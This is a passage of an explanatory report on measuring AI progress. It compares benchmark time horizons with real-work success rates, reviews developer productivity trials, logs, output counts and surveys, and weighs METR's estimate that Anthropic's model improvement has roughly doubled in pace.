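Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It covers only one period, so it gives no trend.

Naam uses both companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate AI's ability to do real work. Naam estimates that AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on capabilities indexes and METR's benchmark are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times higher. By the same comparison, the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied.

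The benchmark side of this comparison is partly inferred, because Naam's nine-hour figure for OpenAI relies on the rule of thumb for converting Epoch Capabilities Index points into time horizons. METR measured a four-hour 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would probably do better, so 15 may be too low, but the larger figure of 33 depends on the rule continuing to hold.

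A bigger uncertainty is whose time OpenAI's estimates describe, because its September explanation refers only to the time "a human would take". METR's times are for people new to a project, and an expert in that area might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experts, its 16 minutes could correspond to as much as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. If they describe newcomers, no correction is needed.

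Naam acknowledges the tenfold difference but replies that the gaps are larger. They are, but a threefold gap would be a much weaker objection to the benchmark than a 33-fold one. The people Naam criticises have also raised this point themselves. METR makes it, and AI 2027's developers, who now run the AI Futures Project, had warned that benchmark times and real-world times could differ significantly.

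Ambiguous and impossible requests also lower the success rate at work. When METR revised its benchmark, it removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions, but nobody does this for a researcher's requests. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools. This adjustment is reasonable for estimating how capable the model is, but less so for estimating how much work it can take over, since most jobs involve dealing with unclear instructions.

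### Why 50% and 80% tell different stories

METR's curve can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation treats the two groups of tasks as typically taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. In October, the odds of success fell by about 37% between the shorter group and the longer one. Extending the curve gives these results:

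| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 50% of the time grew almost as fast as in METR's benchmark trend, where it has recently doubled about every four months. The length they could complete 80% of the time hardly grew. Their success rate fell steeply with task length in March, but more gently in October. The agents had become much better at long tasks without a similar gain in reliability on short ones.

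However, the 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour ones at its lower end. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would be less than five months. The 50% horizon would rise only from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes. If a tenth of the October tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes.

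The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes only by coincidence, since Naam's includes an upward adjustment. OpenAI also reported on more groups of tasks than these two, so Naam had better evidence about short tasks. But a claim that growth was slow between June and October still relies on four months of data from one company, and the mix of delegated tasks may have changed during that time.

Even 80% is too low for many uses. Epoch AI points out that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more.

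The ratio of 33 may also overstate the difference in ability, because both companies' 80% figures fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. If real tasks follow the same pattern, the fall from 30 minutes to 16 reflects very little difference in ability. The fall from nine hours to 30 minutes, about four of the five doublings in the gap, would still need explaining.

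### Freelance projects, staff work and code reviews

Evidence from outside the AI companies' own research teams also shows a gap between test scores and useful work, though its size varies greatly.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

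That rise is better evidence of improvement than OpenAI's success rates, because the projects are fixed and nobody could raise the score by delegating easier ones. The rise also makes the 2.5% figure a poor guide to current systems, although it was reasonable evidence in 2025 that high benchmark scores didn't mean AI could replace freelancers. The projects come with a complete brief and files, so the index is little evidence of how well AI would do jobs in which the worker has to find out what the client wants.

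Epoch AI tested six recent models on work from its own staff and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People graded the models' work against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

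The work could average 82% with no fully acceptable results because the percentage measures how close it came to the standard. An article with excellent research and a wrong conclusion could earn most of the marks and still be unpublishable. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have fixed this. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard when analysing a data centre. The test applies one demanding employer's standard, and other employers may need less.

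METR examined the same problem in software. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, an AI has to resolve real issues from open-source projects, and a solution passes if the code passes automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from three of those projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI's results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were.

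After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a benchmark score of 70% would mean that about 35% of issues were resolved with code a project would accept without changes. Maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were too poorly written. The agents could not revise their code after review, as human programmers normally do, so many of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of work. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better.

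### A level gap and a growth-rate gap

All of this evidence supports a level gap, meaning that at any given time AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks. A separate claim is that there is also a growth-rate gap, meaning that AI is improving more slowly on real work. Naam argues for both, but they affect a forecast very differently.

If the time horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but doubles just as often, it is about five doublings behind. At four months per doubling, real work would reach any given time horizon about 20 months after the benchmarks do. That delay matters to a company planning for next year, but it doesn't grow, so a forecaster can account for it by adding 20 months to the date the benchmark trend gives.

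If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon doubles once a year, the gap grows fourfold each year. A 33-fold difference becomes 132-fold after one year and more than 500-fold after two. Going from 16-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks takes a little over seven doublings, which is about two and a half years at the faster rate and more than seven years at the slower one. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do today could therefore disagree by almost five years about when it will complete 40-hour tasks.

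The evidence is mixed on whether AI improves more slowly on real work than on tests. OpenAI's 80% figures suggest that it does, but its 50% figures suggest only a small difference. In METR's code review, approval by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, though METR called this result only suggestive. But Todd cites METR's 2025 finding that AI improved at a similar rate on messier tasks, though none was as messy as original research. The Remote Labor Index also shows that performance on paid work can rise very quickly, at least when the brief is clear and the result is easy to compare with a professional's.

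Forecasters should therefore treat the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work as established but its size as uncertain, and try more than one growth rate for performance on real work. Measuring repeatedly on a fixed sample of real requests, with the same people judging the results, would narrow the range of plausible rates. Several more months of success rates on whatever tasks researchers happen to delegate would narrow it much less.

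## Measuring how much AI speeds up the people who use it

How much time an agent saves its user depends on how long its results take to check, as well as how often it succeeds. Researchers therefore can't measure uplift from success rates alone and have to study the people using the agent.

Nobody can watch the same person do the same work both with AI and without it, so every method has to estimate what would have happened in the other case. Randomised trials randomly assign which tasks or people go without AI. Work logs record what people did with AI, and someone then estimates how long it would have taken without it. Output counts compare how much people produce before and after they adopt AI. In surveys, people estimate the difference themselves. These methods are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, but a trial that the most enthusiastic AI users avoid may be worse than a good set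 of logs.

### Speed, value and work nobody would have done

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week, half on coding and half on meetings and other work that AI doesn't help with. AI cuts the coding from 20 hours to 10. The programmer spends the 10 saved hours building dashboards and other small tools with AI. These tools would have taken 100 hours to build by hand, so nobody would have built them. The team values them about as much as 16 hours of the programmer's ordinary work.

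| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the original coding? | 20 hours ÷ 10 hours | 2 times |
| How much faster is everything now done with AI? | 120 hours ÷ 20 hours | 6 times |
| How much more is the week's work worth? | 56 hours ÷ 40 hours | 1.4 times |

All three answers are correct. A trial on tasks chosen in advance would give roughly the first, and work logs or a count of lines of code would give roughly the second. The third matters most to an employer or a forecaster and is the hardest to measure.

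### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, though the tools it tested are now out of date. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

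The developers defined the issues before the coin flip, so longer code or splitting one job into several could not improve the result for AI.

Over 246 issues, access to AI made the work take 19% longer, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

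The developers were reasonably good at judging which issues would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found working with AI less tiring, which could explain why slower work felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

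The trial was small, and these developers knew their code so well that AI could help them only a little. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and thought people working on new projects or in unfamiliar code might gain a lot. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026), by contrast, describes three randomised experiments on 4,867 developers, in which those given an older code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained most. The two results are compatible, since the people, the tools and the measure of success all differed.

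### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more. An 18% cut means working about 1.2 times as fast.

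Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away.

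This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, for an overall saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial because they would be the most painful to do by hand, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

This argument assumes that people who expect a large gain from AI get one, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested the assumption on the follow-up's data. The speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. Their predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, though the effect was modest, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show what happened on tasks that developers did not submit. METR's *Progress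 Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration". This judgment is reasonable, but it relies on the likely direction of the bias and on conversations with developers as well as on the measured times.

Many developers were also running several agents at once by then, and could not easily say how long they had spent on each task.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more people might refuse to take part. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026), a small trial with fixed tasks, two developers attempted each of six robotics tasks with an agent and two attempted it without. On the first day, those with the agent finished only 3 of their 12 attempts within the time limit and were never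 faster than those without it. On one task, the two without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time at 30. The agent helped somewhat with documentation, where its users' work partly met the requirements and the others' did not. With so few people, the result could easily be chance, but specialised work may still gain little from tools that help greatly elsewhere.

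### Estimating the missing half from work logs

Researchers can still study how people use AI when those people won't work without it. Amy Deng of METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work by hand. Deng divided this estimate by the time each person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed something. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

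Deng treats these figures as rough upper limits on uplift. The language model usually overestimated how long the work would take by hand, judging by 34 estimates from staff. People also work faster in their own specialities than a generic engineer would. The biggest problem is work that nobody would have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that the equivalent of three and a half, making up about 47% of the estimated time by hand, would not have happened without AI. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates of the effort behind OpenAI's Codex software, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

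Logs also leave out the time people spend on other work. Deng describes a researcher who codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed, then spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the uplift is 2.5 rather than 4, even if all of the work was worth doing. If coding had filled half the day before AI, the partial-automation formula would give only 1.6. Anyone who claims that AI speeds up "half the job" therefore needs to specify whether they mean half the working time before AI or half the working time with it.

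The person with the highest figure had more than two agents running at once on average, while the others usually had between one and one and a half. Running agents in parallel may produce real uplift that METR's trials missed because they timed one task at a time. It may also lead people to start more tasks of little value, and we can't tell which from the transcripts.

### Counting what people produce

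Counting output avoids the need to guess about time, and companies already have the data. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in January 2026. It compared the number of pull requests they merged (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) with a forecast based partly on colleagues who never used the agents. Adopters merged about 24% more than forecast (range 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted for the four months of the study. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, they correctly found almost no effect.

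That check makes the result more believable, but the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and they may have done so when they were starting busier projects. Pull requests also range from corrected typos to major new features.

The gain from AI usually shrinks as researchers measure something closer to what users receive. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

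| What the researchers counted | Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them | Companies that adopted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished work | +20% in software releases | No significant change in completed tasks or features |

The columns differ partly because one follows individual adopters and the other whole companies, where some people may hardly use the agents. But both show the same decline from the first row to the last. Code review is a likely cause, since Chen and Stratton found that the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. That is well below 1, so more AI output alone would soon stop adding much. They also found more new apps in three of the four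 app marketplaces they checked, but no increase in the use of new apps in any of the four.

These results describe software up to spring 2026. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to disappear if AI's code gets good enough to need less checking, although their data did not yet show this.

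### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic itself calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, Kwa tried to work out how large the true gain might be for a researcher. The simplest version of the model is

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the researcher's uplift, *M* is how many times more code they produce, and *β* is the share of their time that coding took before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. It is much less than 8 because code is only one ingredient of research, and adding more of one ingredient helps less and less.

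Kwa's estimate relies on five assumptions:

- A line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025.
- Coding used to take half of a researcher's time.
- AI does not speed up the other half.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.
- Code can replace other research work to a fixed degree, given by the elasticity of substitution.

The last of these hardly affects the answer when code output has risen about eightfold. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would have moved time away from coding as it got faster, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they would have spent more time on it, and a speedup of about five would be enough. The difference in coding speedup nearly cancels the difference in how well code substitutes for other work. The table changes one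 assumption at a time. Kwa calculated the rows on elasticity and other work, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Change to the assumptions | Inferred uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, or of 2 | 2.75, or 2.9 |
| Coding took 30% of the time, or 70% | 1.9, or 4.3 |
| Useful code rose 4 times, not 8 | 2.0 |
| Useful code rose 2.5 times | 1.6 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 |

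The result depends most on the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and kept it fixed throughout. If the true share was below a third, the uplift falls below 2. Anthropic could presumably find the true share by asking its longer-serving researchers or checking old calendars.

An error in that share could make the estimate too high or too low, whereas the assumption about lines of code is more likely to make it too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the issues where they could use AI. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. That model gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 on its own, and 1.8 to 2.1 when combined with a correction for wordier code.

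Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's who helped lead the 2025 trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5 times than 8. The formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise to 8 times. This answers the point about length well but the point about value less well, because better agents also make it easier to produce code that nobody needs. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 for a researcher, not for the whole company.

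### Asking people

Surveys are a cheap way to ask people directly how much AI adds to the value of their work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The median answer for speed was higher, at 3 times, as expected if people use AI for extra work of lower value.

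METR has doubts about the size of the reported gains. Respondents reported gains for March 2025, which fell within the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial covered different people, so both results can be true, but it also showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. Two of the survey's questions about value should have produced roughly the same answer but did not. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

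The sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that they believed their answers. But a worker can value a tool because it makes the job more pleasant, and METR considers the salary answer weak evidence of productivity.

There is no standard correction for such answers. Subtracting the 39-point gap between felt and measured time in the 2025 trial would be a mistake, because that gap came from 16 people using early tools, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. Anthropic's staff polls, including the later one with an answer of about 12 times, have the same weakness. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to judge what the extra work was worth.

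### Questions to ask about "X times more productive"

- More of what? Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in research on AI coding assistants and productivity, while a typical study used only five. Percentages add to the confusion: 50% less time means twice the speed, but 50% more output means only 1.5 times.
- Compared with what? Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a newer kind of agent. The gain over having no AI could be larger.
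- Who is in the average? Kwa notes that Anthropic's figure of eight is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it doesn't describe the median contributor. A few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.
- Does the figure cover the whole job, or only the hours spent with AI?
- Did anyone use the extra output? If reviewers have a growing pile of changes to check, some of the gain exists only on paper.
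- Who did the counting, and what do they sell? Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a larger gain from GitHub's agent than from Anthropic's. They work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

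## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI development as a whole

AI can make individual researchers more productive without making their company's models improve faster, so judging whether AI is speeding up AI development as a whole requires measuring the models' progress as well as the researchers' productivity. The usual method is to estimate how fast a company's models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and look for the cause of any difference.

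### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, since the best models saturate it and much weaker ones score close to zero. A capabilities index puts many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

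Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models can be placed on the same scale without being scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and *a* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 would score 50%, one at 140 would score 73%, one at 150 would score 88% and one at 160 would score 95%. The step from 150 to 160 adds only seven percentage points, and a few faulty questions could hide a difference that small. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

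The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the scores, plotted against release dates. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, a score of 128.8, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, a score of 135.8. That is a rise of 7 points in just under nine months, or about 9.5 points a year. But each score has an uncertainty range, and if the two scores were at opposite ends of their ranges, the rise could be as small as 2 points or as large as 13. Adding more models narrows the uncertainty, but a slope measured over a single year is still rough.

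Acceleration is the new slope divided by the old one. When the index rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so a doubled slope means that the horizon doubles twice as often, not that the newest model is twice as good.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR applied this method to Anthropic's own index, AECI, in an investigation published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

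Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

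METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

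METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its interviewees said AI still mainly assisted researchers rather than making major contributions alone.

The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 according to The Indian Express. Including these models helps explain why METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's recent estimates, which were at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in that for Claude Haiku 5.5.

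### Whether progress sped up

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and Zvi accepts that the public models alone could show one large jump with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased internal models matter because they stayed on a steeper line after the jump, which is hard to explain if the jump was the only change.

A one-time jump could still account for part of the measured acceleration. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually large training run adds another 10, the index rises 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual rate, and then goes back to rising 15 a year. Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection to METR's figure. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and allowing for that reduces the acceleration to about 1.4.

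In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep fits the scores quite well. When dprkay assumed that researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from Mythos, the later slope was 1.69 times the earlier one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. The unpublished evidence may explain METR's confidence, but outsiders can't use it to choose between 1.4 and 2.

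Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the best scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, and coding agents had little to do with the speedup.

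There is good evidence for the earlier speed-up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures of AI progress it examined. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

If agents were the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should show a second speed-up by now, because its researchers use agents heavily too. nostalgebraist sees no sign that the industry's best scores have sped up twice. This is a serious objection, though public scores leave out OpenAI's internal models, and the change at Anthropic became clear from its own internal models. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can shift compute into reasoning training without its total growing any faster.

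METR got an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison would hide some of its progress.

The combined growth rate of several companies can also change when none of their individual rates has. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

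| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.6 |
| An allowance for Mythos's larger training run (Ord) | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's judgment on all its evidence | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

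All these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But they rely on much of the same data, and METR says that Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up.

The figures also apply only to tasks with clear answers. AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks, and a doubling of the index's slope is no evidence that this gap is closing. An index can also miss progress once its tests are too easy. METR gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

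### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Attributing 80% of an acceleration to AI means crediting it with 80% of the extra progress. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year of progress. On this reading, the company would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

The published evidence for AI's role is mostly circumstantial. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. Anthropic's researchers described testing many more ideas than they could have tried by hand. A hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it lasted.

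METR considers the staff polls' figure of 12 times, double that of a few months earlier, very weak evidence. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that an uplift of about that size is what a doubled pace would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The argument has four steps:

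1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the uplift.
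3. Research work must therefore speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the required uplift may be about ten.

The match with the polls is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. It shows how large the uplift would have to be, but gives no separate evidence that the uplift was that large. The same reasoning gives a smaller speedup if it starts from Kwa's July estimate that AI had made an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, so if methods and compute had contributed equally to progress before, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate used data from the spring and counted only the gains from coding agents, so the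 true uplift could well have been higher by October, but it would have had to roughly quadruple to explain the doubling.

Other inputs grew too. By dprkay's count, METR's report quotes 11 researchers, of whom two mentioned hiring and one of those called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only a note that it was a "non-AI factor".

The most detailed challenge to the 80% figure concerns the chips that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models. It did not rule out faster growth in the compute used to test ideas, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. Tadepalli, an economist, uses a model in which

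software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If AI multiplies research labour by four, the first term rises 2.1-fold. A company in that position has good reason to buy more chips for experiments, because its researchers now have more ideas to test. If it also quadruples its experiment compute, the second term rises 1.9-fold, and progress is four times as fast. AI then gets 55% of the credit and the extra chips get 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute with 36%.

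This calculation assumes that Anthropic could keep buying chips at the same price. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false. If prices rose, a company would buy fewer chips, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. That share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its use.

Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI gave researchers more to test, neither part of the gain would have happened without AI, and crediting AI with the whole 80% would be reasonable. The split matters more to someone deciding how to slow progress. Tadepalli argues that the split strengthens the case for rules that limit computing power for research.

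### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Even holding AI progress at double its earlier pace would require AI to keep improving as a research tool. Cotra explains that each improvement takes more work than the last and Anthropic can hire people only so fast, so AI has to supply ever more labour. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate suggests that the speed-up could not yet sustain itself without growth in outside inputs.

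The cost of running agents is another possible limit. dprkay reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agent use by its heaviest users doubled in about five weeks, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. After four more doublings, that would be $120,000 a day. OpenAI's real costs may be a tenth of the list price, but that would delay the problem by only three or four doublings unless agents also became more efficient.

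However, METR warns that some growth rates may have risen again recently. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only late in the year. A single straight line through the whole period would hide such a change. Cotra and others extrapolate from the acceleration to very short timelines, but anyone who accepts Ord's explanation would expect progress to slow once the effect of the larger training run has passed.

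Scores from new models should help decide between these views. Anthropic's best score would rise 14 to 15 points in six months at the recent slope of about 29 points a year, but only 7 or 8 points at the earlier slope. Individual scores are too noisy for one release to show which slope is right, but several releases should be enough to show whether the steeper one has continued.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

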